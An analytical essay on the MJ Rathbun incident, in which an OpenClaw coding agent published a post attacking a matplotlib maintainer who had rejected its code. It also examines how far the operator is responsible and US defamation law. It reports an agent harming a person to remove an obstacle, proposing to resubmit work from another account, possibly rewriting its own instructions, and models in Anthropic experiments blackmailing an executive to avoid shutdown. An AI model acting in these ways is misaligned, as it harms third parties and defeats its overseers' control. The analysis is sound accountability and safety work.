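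If the Molty prompt was the source, one argument for gradual self-editing is weaker, because the machine-like style that Shambaugh noticed in many lines could equally come from a single rewrite at the operator's request. But the prompt does not account for the lines whose authorship matters most: the "God" line, "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and the permissive "Only Real Rule".

The operator said that the agent spent time on Moltbook early on, and assumed that SOUL.md had changed there. This could happen if an agent reads other agents' posts on a scheduled run, saves something from them in its memory, and rewrites SOUL.md to match in a later session. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) studies how scheduled runs can let unwanted material into an agent's memory. The agent might have written "Don't stand down" if it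 had read many complaints about humans on Moltbook, but the operator might also have written it because they liked how it sounded.

MJ Rathbun's own account doesn't establish who wrote its SOUL.md. The agent wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." It could not have known which was true unless its files contained a record of the changes. A dated history of SOUL.md would settle who wrote it, but the operator has not published one.

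Some later papers have treated the self-editing as a fact, though Shambaugh had offered it only as a possibility. Wilson and colleagues stopped their agents from changing SOUL.md because of the "personality drift" that they said he had documented.

### What happens when agents edit themselves?

The little evidence available does not suggest that self-editing usually makes agents hostile. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user found that their OpenClaw agent had kept most of the default file and added a short section on what it had learned. When asked why it had not changed more, the agent said it lacked the experience to rewrite "the foundational stuff".

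*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put 25 agents in a simulated world where they competed for water. Each agent had a fixed profile and an editable copy, which it could revise after enough important events. Seven started as ruthless characters. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits to their editable profiles, 27 of them promises not to deceive themselves. One ruthless agent added, "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power."

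Ng and colleagues break down the results by character for three runs, and in those runs no group ended with fewer limits than it began with. MJ Rathbun supposedly did end with fewer, but the circumstances were different. Ng's agents all used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and each saw its original profile beside the current one whenever it considered a change. Most also died of thirst, often before they could revise anything.

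Changes in an agent's memory may be harder to undo than changes in SOUL.md. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a cautious self-description, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent saved memories from conversations with users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the cautious description but left the memories. Another model scored the answers for decisiveness:

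- cautious description, no memories: 2.0
- decisive description, with memories: 7.0
- cautious description restored, memories kept: 5.4

Of the 5.0 points the change had added, 3.4 (68%) remained. The test used only five tasks and one small model. It also didn't include an agent that had the memories but had never had the decisive description. The memories alone might have produced the same result, because they recorded that users wanted fast answers.

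So restoring MJ Rathbun's default SOUL.md might not have been enough. If the agent saved "Fight back" and "Research is weaponizable" in its memory as well as on its blog, those lessons would have reached the model in later sessions whatever the personality file contained.

### Three explanations for the attack

**The model played a character.** A language model continues text, and SOUL.md described someone proud, blunt and unwilling to back down. *Moltbook*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a version of this idea called simulator theory. When someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe, it role-plays a helpful assistant, according to the essay, but the person still gets a real recipe. In the same way, an agent could role-play a wronged programmer and publish a real attack.

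If this is right, the agent's conduct should change when the description of its character changes. The apology fits, because the operator told the agent to act more professionally either before it apologized or at about the same time. The apology doesn't contradict the line "Don't stand down", because that line applies only when the agent is right, and the maintainers had explained at length why it was wrong. The lack of further attacks also fits, if the new instruction stayed in the agent's context or memory.

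**The agent tried to remove an obstacle.** Its task was to get fixes accepted, and Shambaugh had rejected one. A reader of The Shamblog called snickerbockers pointed out that Shambaugh had cited the agent's website as his reason for closing the pull request, and suggested that the agent "addressed the 'problem'" by using the same website to shame him into merging the code.

If this explanation is right, the agent would choose whatever seemed likely to get its code merged. Its plan to appeal to the other maintainers fits, as does its later suggestion to resubmit a PySCF pull request from a different account. An apology would also make sense, because the agent would need maintainers' goodwill for future pull requests.

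But the attack was a poor way to get code merged. The agent could have asked Shambaugh to reconsider, but the Two Hours post mentions no such request and describes the comment in the thread as a link and a "callout". The agent also met later obstacles, including the one at PySCF, without attacking anyone else. That counts slightly against this explanation, although criticism of the first attack may have taught the agent that attacks don't work.

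**The model imitated call-out posts.** Programmers were publishing furious essays about rejected contributions long before agents existed, and language models learn from such essays. Jeff, another reader of The Shamblog, thought the agent had no feelings to hurt and was just responding "the way it sees other responses on the internet".

If the agent was imitating call-out posts, its own post would have the genre's usual features, whether or not they served a purpose. The Gatekeeping post has a named villain, a hidden motive and a principle at stake. Imitation would also explain why the agent invented thoughts for Shambaugh, since call-out posts usually describe what the villain was really thinking. The Truce post, with "Lessons Learned" in its title, belongs to an equally familiar genre, the public apology. In most such stories the feud ends with the apology, which may be why this one did.

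Imitation does not explain why this agent attacked when others did not. Maintainers were already rejecting many AI contributions, but Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this one. Other agents' models had presumably learned from much the same text, so something particular to MJ Rathbun must have made the difference, and the best candidate is its unusually combative SOUL.md. The character and imitation explanations therefore complement each other, since the file would explain the agent's attitude and the training text would explain the form of its attack.

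The apology and the lack of later attacks don't help much in choosing between the three explanations, because so many people corrected the agent within hours. They are better evidence against a lasting grudge. A more useful test would be to give many copies of an agent the same rejection, some with the default file and some with MJ Rathbun's, and count the attacks. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

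### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

The strongest experimental support for the obstacle explanation predates the case. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional business. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to change the company's direction and shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

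Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a version of the scenario that the researchers adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. When the researchers removed both the conflict of goals and the threat of replacement, the models did not blackmail him. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

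The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and some models suspected they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Gomez later gave models in the same scenario a way to report a concern, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell from 39% of runs to about 1%, averaged over ten models. MJ Rathbun's nearest equivalent was sending a message to its operator, which didn't guarantee a pause or an independent review.

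Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic thought the earlier behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, which is a form of the imitation explanation. The zero scores are encouraging, but they come from a famous test and don't show how a model would behave in an unfamiliar dispute. Ng and colleagues used Haiku 4.5, which may partly explain why their agents became more scrupulous.

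Shambaugh saw his own case as a sign that agents could carry out blackmail threats. The two cases are alike in that nobody, as far as is known, had told the model to harm anyone, and it used information about a person who had blocked its work. But blackmail requires a threat, and MJ Rathbun gave up any leverage the material might have had by publishing it at once. The material was also already public, and the agent stood to lose only a small code change and had many other issues to work on.

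The Anthropic models also had no combative personality file, so their behaviour shows that a goal and an obstacle can be enough to produce harm in an artificial setting, but not that they caused this attack. MJ Rathbun's private reasoning from that night, if OpenClaw saved it, would be much better evidence, because models in the Anthropic tests often wrote out why blackmail would work before they tried it.

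Knowing which model was running on the night of the attack would also help explain it, but the operator used several and did not say which. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, the software records the model's provider and version in its configuration, so the operator's machine may show which one it was. Different models may even have written the Gatekeeping and Truce posts, in which case the switch alone could explain the agent's change in stance.

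## How far is the operator responsible?

The operator bears most of the moral responsibility for the attack, even if they didn't order the Gatekeeping post or read it in advance. If they told the truth about that, they were careless rather than malicious. They ran an agent with a combative personality file and a public website, told it to answer people without asking first, and left the post online after they learned about it.

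### What the operator admitted

Before the attack, the operator had set up MJ Rathbun to need very little attention. In the statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator said the agent managed its own reminders for almost everything, from finding projects to responding to issues. The operator could follow what the agent was doing by reading its blog instead of getting messages from it.

The operator took some care to protect themselves by using a sealed-off machine, separate accounts and a rotation of models. They were less concerned about the risk to other people, writing, "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account."

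While the agent was running, the operator sent it short messages such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported comments, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", but that does not establish what they wrote on the night of the attack.

The post on The Shamblog and the AI Incident Database's copy of it both lack the "not" in the operator's denial. The copy derives from Shambaugh's text, so it isn't evidence of who dropped the word. The Decoder reported the passage as a denial.

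The operator's only correction after the attack was the remark about acting more professionally; "That was it," they wrote. The agent then ran for six more days, and the operator did not explain why. On 12 February, Simon Willison wrote on his weblog (2026) that it was unclear whether the owner was paying any attention. By the operator's own account, they were paying some attention, since they had answered the agent's report.

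The operator eventually apologised, anonymously and with a condition: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh had already described the harm in three long posts, so there was little excuse for the "if". According to a closing notice on the agent's GitHub profile, its activity would end on 17 February and its virtual machine would be permanently deleted. If the operator did delete the machine, they may have destroyed the best evidence for their own account.

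### Could the operator have foreseen and prevented the attack?

The operator could hardly have predicted this particular attack, since Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like it. But they only needed to expect that an unsupervised agent would sooner or later send or publish something it shouldn't.

There had been public warnings of that. A week before the attack, Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported that software engineer Chris Boyd had given his agent access to his text messages, and it sent more than 500 to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. On 12 February, Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, reported security experts' warnings about the software. This report came too late to help the operator foresee the attack, but MJ Rathbun was still running.

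Boyd's agent was a nuisance but did not attack anyone's character. MJ Rathbun's personality file, together with the work the operator had given the agent, made hostility in particular foreseeable. The file told the agent not to stand down when it was right, and the agent was submitting code to strangers, some of whom were bound to reject it. The operator said they didn't know when that line had appeared in the file, but they could have found it by reading the file, which is about a page long.

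The operator also had plenty of control over the agent, though they chose to use very little of it. They could edit its files, cancel its scheduled tasks, or take away its login for the website while leaving it free to work on code.

The operator's conduct is harder to defend after the attack than before it, because by then they knew there was a problem. They could have read the post, taken it down, put a correction at the top, or written to Shambaugh privately. None of this required making their name public, and they had reason to fear harassment if they did. Shambaugh later wanted the agent's account preserved as a record, but a correction would not have prevented that.

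The agent seems to have done limited harm in the six extra days, since it attacked nobody else. But the accusations stayed up uncorrected, other maintainers had to deal with the agent, and Shambaugh didn't know whether anyone was in charge of it.

There is no sign that the operator made any money from the agent. They got to watch an interesting experiment without the work of supervising it, while maintainers had to deal with the results. The operator acknowledged that this took up maintainers' time and suggested it might be worth it. That may be so, but the maintainers had not agreed to spend their time this way.

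Borgquite, a reader of The Shamblog, proposed making operators pay by charging agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for each pull request. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from somebody. A fee would give operators a reason to check what their agents submit, but it would also keep out people who have good code but can't afford it.

### Is it an excuse not to have looked?

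Mark, another reader, parodied the operator's defence as "I only pulled the trigger, but didn't look". Criticas replied by comparing what the operator did to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The monkey comparison is closer to the operator's account, in which they created the danger but did not choose the target.

Not having ordered the attack makes the operator less blameworthy, but ignorance is a poor excuse when a person has arranged to be ignorant. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith called the earlier choice that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act". One of her examples is a doctor who harms a baby with an outdated treatment because he has not kept up with the medical journals. He means well when he gives the treatment, so if he is at fault, it seems to be for not having read the journals.

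The operator's instruction "You respond, dont ask me" looks like a benighting act, a choice that keeps the person who makes it from learning what they should know. The agent was already reporting comments to the operator, who told it to handle them itself. This is worse than failing to set up a way for the agent to consult the operator, because the operator had one and discouraged the agent from using it.

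Delegation always involves leaving some work unchecked. A manager doesn't read every email an employee sends, and an agent that needs constant supervision saves its user little work. This is a good argument against expecting the operator to have read everything, but a weaker defence of reading nothing, because a manager can also rely on an employee's experience, conscience and fear of being fired.

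MJ Rathbun had few substitutes for these. AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, so Nenad N, a reader who was promoting his own agent software, went a little too far in arguing that "the entire safety layer" was in the personality file. But the operator had no good reason to rely on the models' training to stop a nasty blog post, especially while switching between models.

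Many other people were probably running OpenClaw agents just as carelessly, and their agents attacked nobody. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases where two people make the same choice and only one has a bad result to answer for. If blame depends only on choices, MJ Rathbun's operator was no more to blame than the others for how they set the agent up, though luck does not explain why they left the post up. The operator still owed Shambaugh an apology and a correction, because their agent had harmed him.

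### Is the agent just a tool?

Several of Schneier's readers thought responsibility clearly lay with the operator. Daniel Feenberg wrote that AI can't assume responsibility "any more than a typewriter can", so the human should bear any blame. BCS thought an AI's operator should be as responsible for what it does, in both civil and criminal law, as the operator of a car or a gun. BCS added that questions of intent and negligence would remain, but that they already arise with other tools.

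*Stop Anthropomorphizing Lines of Code*, a Literary Hub essay about xAI's chatbot Grok, cites a warning from a 1979 IBM training document that "a computer can never be held accountable". By March 2026, worry about people using software to avoid responsibility was common enough to have its own phrase, "accountability laundering". Ahmed (2026) proposed the phrase as the words of the year in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

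The tool view is right that the agent shouldn't take the blame. Nobody can make MJ Rathbun compensate Shambaugh, and punishing it would mean little more than editing or deleting some files. But the user doesn't necessarily bear all of the blame. The agent's makers may share it, as a car's manufacturer may when the brakes fail.

The typewriter is also a poor comparison, because it prints only what someone types. Literary Hub's essay makes a better one, comparing the operator to an owner who lets an aggressive dog off its leash. The owner doesn't choose whom the dog bites and may be sincerely surprised when it bites someone, but is still responsible for letting it loose.

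### The responsibility gap

The main philosophical challenge to the tool view is older than language models. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
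2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
3. There will therefore be some harms for which it is unfair to blame either of them, and the machine can't take the blame instead.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. MJ Rathbun looks like a good example. A company trained the model on more text than anyone could read, the agent could rewrite its own instructions, and the operator claimed not to know where some of those instructions came from.

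One reply is that anyone who chooses to run an unpredictable machine accepts the risk of what it does. Robert Sparrow considered this in *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper about autonomous weapons, and thought it unfair to blame a commander for a weapon's decisions that the commander could not control. His objection has less force here because nobody needed MJ Rathbun to contribute to scientific software, and the operator could have kept it off the public internet without anyone losing much.

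Sven Nyholm offered another reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He argued that machines such as self-driving cars usually act in collaboration with people who set the goals, supervise, and can stop or change the machine, so responsibility belongs mainly to those people. This fits the MJ Rathbun case fairly well. Although the operator supervised the agent little, they gave it its task and could stop it.

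The argument also depends on how precisely someone must be able to predict the harm. Matthias's first condition was met if the operator only had to foresee that the agent might publish something hurtful, but not if they had to foresee a post about Shambaugh's insecurities. People ordinarily hold dog owners and parents to the looser standard, and it seems right here too. Much of what the operator didn't know was in a short text file they could have opened at any time.

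Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separated several problems that Matthias's term combines. One is whether anyone deserves blame, and another is whether anyone can explain and answer for what happened. In the matplotlib case, the first gap is small because the operator was careless in ways that are easy to name. The second is larger because, although the operator gave an explanation, they stayed anonymous, nobody could make them answer further questions, and they said they didn't know why the agent had written the post.

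### The agent's defence of its operator

In a comment that Shambaugh quoted on The Shamblog, MJ Rathbun responded to the claim that the operator was responsible. The agent wrote that a human subordinate "can be corrected, retrained, or terminated", whereas it could only work within the parameters it had been given. It asked what an operator could do to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note".

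Its odd claim that a boss who objects late is less responsible than one who urges restraint beforehand can be read charitably. A boss who warns an employee in advance has evidently seen the danger and looks reckless for going ahead anyway, while one who objects only afterwards may not have seen it coming. But this would excuse the operator only if they had no reason to foresee the danger. It would also reward people for never thinking about what their agents might do.

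The agent understated what an operator can do. Its operator could have rewritten its personality file, changed the model, removed its access to the website, or switched it off. Correcting an agent is in some ways easier than correcting an employee, who has rights and may refuse to change. If the agent could work only within the parameters it was given, that is a reason to assign more responsibility to whoever set them.

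The comment is poor evidence of what the operator did, but its arguments would be equally weak if a person had written them.

### OpenClaw, the model companies and GitHub

Other parties also helped to make the attack possible, but they knew less about this agent and had less control over it.

| Party | Control over MJ Rathbun | What they could change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Nearly complete | The post, the agent's files and its access |
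| OpenClaw's developer | None once the operator had installed it | Default settings and advice to users |
| Model companies | Training of the models; power to refuse service | Later models and terms of use |
| GitHub | Power to remove pages or suspend the account | Rules and tools for all users |

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, couldn't switch off anyone's copy, so his responsibility is for its design. According to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, he said in an interview that access to the project's public chatbot at first depended on a line in its prompt telling it to listen only to him. A developer who relies on written instructions for security should expect some of them to fail.

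MJ Rathbun's file no longer contained the default cautions about public actions. If the operator removed them, the operator bears more of the blame and Steinberger less. If they disappeared because of the Molty prompt, which OpenClaw's own documentation offers to users, some of that blame returns to Steinberger.

Steinberger has since discussed this trade-off in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, where he called balancing convenience with safe enough defaults "a hard game". Users complained when the project tightened restrictions on the workspace, and looser restrictions risked security incidents. The article does not mention MJ Rathbun. *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* (Tews and Kolpakov, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had become a foundation sponsored by OpenAI by 2 March. OpenClaw later reworded the default caution about public actions. There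 is no evidence that either change was a response to this case.

The company whose model wrote the post has some responsibility for training a model that would invent a stranger's motives and publish them. It's unclear which company that was, and no company has said publicly that its model was involved. The operator had also divided the agent's work between models from several companies, which made it harder for any one company to notice a problem.

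On 19 February, Anthropic changed its terms so that customers could no longer use their Claude subscription login in other companies' tools, according to a notice from ZeroClaw, a separate software project. This could affect people who run agents cheaply on a subscription, but the rule doesn't address how an agent treats people, and nothing connects it to MJ Rathbun.

GitHub hosted the agent's account, its website and the thread where it posted the link. It would be unreasonable to expect GitHub to read every page before publication, so its responsibility depends mostly on what it did once it knew about the attack. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account, so it is hard to fault GitHub for leaving the material up. GitHub doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the attack. It has since supported OpenClaw through a fund that trains open-source projects in security, which may make the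 software safer but does little for maintainers who receive pull requests from OpenClaw agents.

Shambaugh called on The Shamblog for rules that would make operators liable, make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and require platforms to enforce this.

### What would reasonable care have required?

The most useful precaution would have been to require a person's approval before the agent published anything about a named individual. Reading the Gatekeeping post would have taken about five minutes. The software needs to enforce this check, because a model may ignore an instruction in its personality file, as MJ Rathbun's did with the one about brevity. Some people who run similar agents already have such a check for emails and chat messages, where the software sends what the agent has written only after the user opens a link and approves it.

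Requiring approval for everything would make agents much less useful. The UN University Campus Computing Centre describes an OpenClaw agent that negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept, and another that filed a rebuttal to an insurer's refusal without being asked. Approval for every outgoing message would have delayed both. Requiring approval only for public posts about named people would have affected neither, and MJ Rathbun could still have blogged about array functions without approval.

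Under a narrow rule that lets an agent reply to maintainers freely, the agent could still put its attack in a comment, which is also public and addressed to a named person. The operator could require approval for replies too, but the agent would then often have to wait until morning to answer a reviewer's question. That delay seems tolerable for an agent making small speed improvements.

The operator should also have kept a readable private log. They used the public blog for this purpose, so strangers could read about the agent's conduct before the operator did. A private log would have been just as convenient. Nobody could read every command from 59 hours of activity, but the software could list each day's new posts, messages to people and changes to SOUL.md, which would take a few minutes to read.

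Logs are also useful to other people. Steinberger told GitHub that transcripts of a contributor's conversation with an agent were "incredibly valuable" when reviewing a pull request. Logs can contain passwords and private messages, so an operator would have to check them before sharing. Reasonable care would also mean keeping the logs after an incident like this one, rather than deleting the machine that held them.

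Finally, the operator should have been able to stop the agent quickly, and should have done so on learning about the attack. Stopping an agent can be difficult. When Meta's director of AI safety found her OpenClaw agent deleting her emails in bulk, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Krebs on Security, 2026). An operator should test a way of stopping the agent remotely before leaving it alone. If the agent works through GitHub, the operator could cancel its login from a web browser, which would stop it posting there even if the program kept running.

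Pausing the agent would only have delayed some small fixes to scientific software by a few days, and the operator could have used the time to read the post and the personality file. A contact address on the agent's profile, even an anonymous one, would have let Shambaugh ask for that pause on the first morning.

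## Could the law reach an anonymous operator?

A US court could probably help a victim find and sue someone in the operator's position, but the Gatekeeping post would make a weak case. Nobody seems to have sued over it. Shambaugh mentions no lawsuit in his posts, and he told Weiss in March that he didn't consider the post libellous. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes that California gives people one year from publication to sue for libel and Florida gives two. He therefore still has time to sue, though one-year deadlines like California's will expire around 11 February 2027.

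### What a plaintiff must prove

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who keeps a count of lawsuits over AI output, described libel to Lawfare as a false statement of fact that damages the reputation of a person or company. Libel is the written form of defamation. In the United States a plaintiff generally has to prove four things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact about the plaintiff.
2. The defendant published it, which means communicating it to at least one other person.
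3. The defendant was at fault, through carelessness or something worse.
4. The statement caused harm.

The first element would give Shambaugh the most trouble. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court declined to protect a statement merely because it begins with "I think". Courts ask whether the words state or imply something that evidence could prove false. If a writer sets out true facts and draws a harsh conclusion from them, courts usually protect the conclusion, because readers can see what it rests on. Four claims from the Gatekeeping post show how this might work:

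| Claim in the post | Fact or opinion | Main problem for a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" | Mostly fact | He did close the request because an agent sent it |
| He hid comments by other bots | Fact | Hiding bot comments is ordinary moderation, so the claim hardly damages him |
| He was a hypocrite | Opinion | The post listed the contributions it relied on |
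| He acted from "insecurity, plain and simple" | Opinion | Nobody can prove or disprove the motive |

The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported the maintainers' verdict on the code. They reached that verdict after Shambaugh had closed the request, so it doesn't make the first claim false.

The agent also invented a thought for Shambaugh about his value and put it in quotation marks. The Supreme Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that made-up quotations can be defamatory if readers would take them for the person's real words. But few readers would think a blogger had a record of Shambaugh's private thoughts.

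Shambaugh's best argument would concern the post's accusation of hypocrisy. The *Milkovich* court also recognised that an opinion can mislead when the facts given for it are incomplete. The post listed his accepted speed improvements but left out the project's reasons for treating the agent differently. A reader who didn't know those reasons might conclude that he had broken his own rule. But "hypocrite" is a loose word, and a judge could well dismiss the claim.

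Shambaugh could easily show that the post was published, since strangers read it on a public website, but it would be harder to show who published it. Law Disrupted's *Defamation and AI*, a podcast for litigators, points out that defamation law assumes a human speaker. An agent isn't a legal person, so Shambaugh would have to sue a human or a company.

The operator might count as the publisher even without having seen the text. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, treats communicating defamatory words through a negligent act as publication. It also covers a person who knowingly and unreasonably leaves defamatory words on property they control. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court let a woman's claim go to a jury because a tavern's bartender hadn't removed a message about her from the restroom wall after her husband complained. The operator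 was in a similar position once they knew what the post contained, although they admitted only to hearing about the negative reactions.

Harm would be another weak point in a lawsuit. A plaintiff can claim for humiliation and distress as well as lost money, but Shambaugh told Weiss that the attack had not bothered him personally, and a defence lawyer would quote that.

### Fault when the operator never read the post

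How much fault Shambaugh would have to prove depends on whether he counts as a public figure. A public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true, a standard misleadingly called "actual malice". For private people, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets states require only negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Volokh told Lawfare that negligence may be enough for a private person who can prove a loss.

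Shambaugh was probably a private figure when the agent attacked him. On The Shamblog, he counted himself among the "common people" who had previously escaped such attacks. A few volunteer comments on GitHub seem too little to make him a public figure on the subject of AI contributions, though the operator could argue that Shambaugh had joined a public debate about them. His later interviews shouldn't count either, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot make someone a public figure through the defamation itself.

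The distinction between public and private figures would probably decide the case. If the operator didn't read the post, they can't have doubted what it claimed, so a public figure suing them would almost certainly lose. Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the truth as actual malice, but there is no sign that the operator suspected a particular accusation was false and chose not to check. Their instruction to the agent not to ask before responding was a general habit.

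Shambaugh could try to rely on the agent's state of mind instead. An employer can be liable for what an employee writes as part of the job, even if the employer never sees it, because the law attributes the employee's fault to the employer. An AI agent may have no fault to attribute. *Can AI Defame?*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring on an early AI case, sets out the defence that a model's inventions involve no human choice and so can't meet the actual malice requirement.

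Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *Law of Risky Agents* that because AI agents have no intentions, courts should hold the people who use them to objective standards such as negligence. They also argue that using software in place of a person shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care. Under this approach, a court would compare MJ Rathbun's operator with a reasonable person running an agent that publishes under its own name, and wouldn't need to decide what the agent knew.

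By that comparison, the operator looks negligent, because a careful publisher would read an accusation against a named person before printing it. The operator's best defence is that nobody had seen an agent do this before, but that applies only to the night of the attack.

Volokh wrote on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that there is much to be said both for and against negligence liability in defamation. The usual worry is that people will publish less if they must pay for honest mistakes. He quotes Justice Byron White's answer that businesses outside the media already pay for the damage they cause, and suggests that the same could reasonably apply to AI companies. The argument seems at least as good for operators who let an agent publish text they haven't read, since readers would lose little of value if they stopped.

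Shambaugh would face the same difficulties if he sued under another label, such as negligence. California makes people liable for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", according to an analysis by the state legislature, but judges generally apply the constitutional limits on defamation to any claim based on the same words.

### What California's AB 316 changes

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) removes an operator's obvious defence, that the agent did it by itself. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about six weeks before the attack.

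The law added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from EPIC, a privacy organisation, describes the section as a rule for businesses and gives defamatory content as one example of the harms it covers. But the text applies to any defendant, so it would include a hobbyist.

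Defendants may still offer other defences under the section, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may argue that somebody else was partly at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". If Shambaugh sued under California law, the operator could not deny responsibility on the grounds that the agent acted alone, but could still argue that they had no reason to expect a coding agent to attack anyone and that the company behind the model deserved part of the blame. That was always the more promising defence, so AB 316 would do little to weaken this operator's position.

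The California law also creates no new liability. Shambaugh would still have to prove all four elements of defamation, and a state law can't lower the level of fault that the US Constitution requires. It isn't clear that California law would apply, because in cases about material published nationwide, courts usually look first to the law of the state where the plaintiff lives.

### How courts have treated false statements by AI

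Volokh counted nine defamation suits over AI output filed in US courts by mid-June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The best-known ones target the company that built the system, and none of those involves an agent that published on its own website.

| Case | Alleged falsehood | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
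| Starbuck v. Meta | A chatbot put an activist at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | Starbuck dropped the case |
| Starbuck v. Google | Google's Bard accused him of sexual assault | A judge let it proceed in July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A search summary reported a state lawsuit against a solar company | Returned to Minnesota state court in January 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Search summaries called an author a convicted murderer | Keene amended his complaint in October 2026 |

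Walters is the only one of these cases that a court decided on the evidence. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters had embezzled money. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds: a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had not shown damages. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers these grounds relatively conventional.

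The first ground depended heavily on the circumstances. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists the facts the court relied on. ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and the journalist had the real complaint and worked out within about ninety minutes that the output was untrue. The Gatekeeping post carried no such warnings. Its readers were strangers who had to go looking for anything to check it against, and some believed it. An operator would therefore find it harder than OpenAI did to argue that nobody took the words seriously.

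Starbuck's defamation case against Google can go ahead, but the ruling means only that he may try to prove his allegations. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), in which Volokh discusses the case, describes Delaware's rules on what a plaintiff must allege at the start as unusually permissive.

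Part of the ruling bears on MJ Rathbun's comments about itself. Starbuck says that Google built a bias against him into its model, and that the chatbot told him so. Adams refused to rule out, before any evidence had come in, that the AI could review its own programming. If other judges agree, a plaintiff might be allowed to demand an operator's records based on what the agent wrote about its instructions. At trial such a comment should count for little, since a model can make up claims about itself as easily as it can about Shambaugh.

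Wolf River Electric has much better evidence of harm than Shambaugh. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a customer who, according to the complaint, cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed. The company claimed losses of $24.7 million for 2024 alone. It also appears not to be a public figure, which in Volokh's view makes its case considerably stronger than earlier ones. The January ruling decided only which court should hear the case, because Google had 30 days to move it to federal court and took almost three months. There seems to have been no later ruling.

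The facts of James Keene's suit against Google are closer to what the operator did after the attack. Keene alleges that Google's summaries continued to include false claims about him until at least late September 2026, long after he had told the company they were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed that month. If Keene wins because Google ignored his warnings, victims will have a stronger argument against operators who learn about a false post and leave it online.

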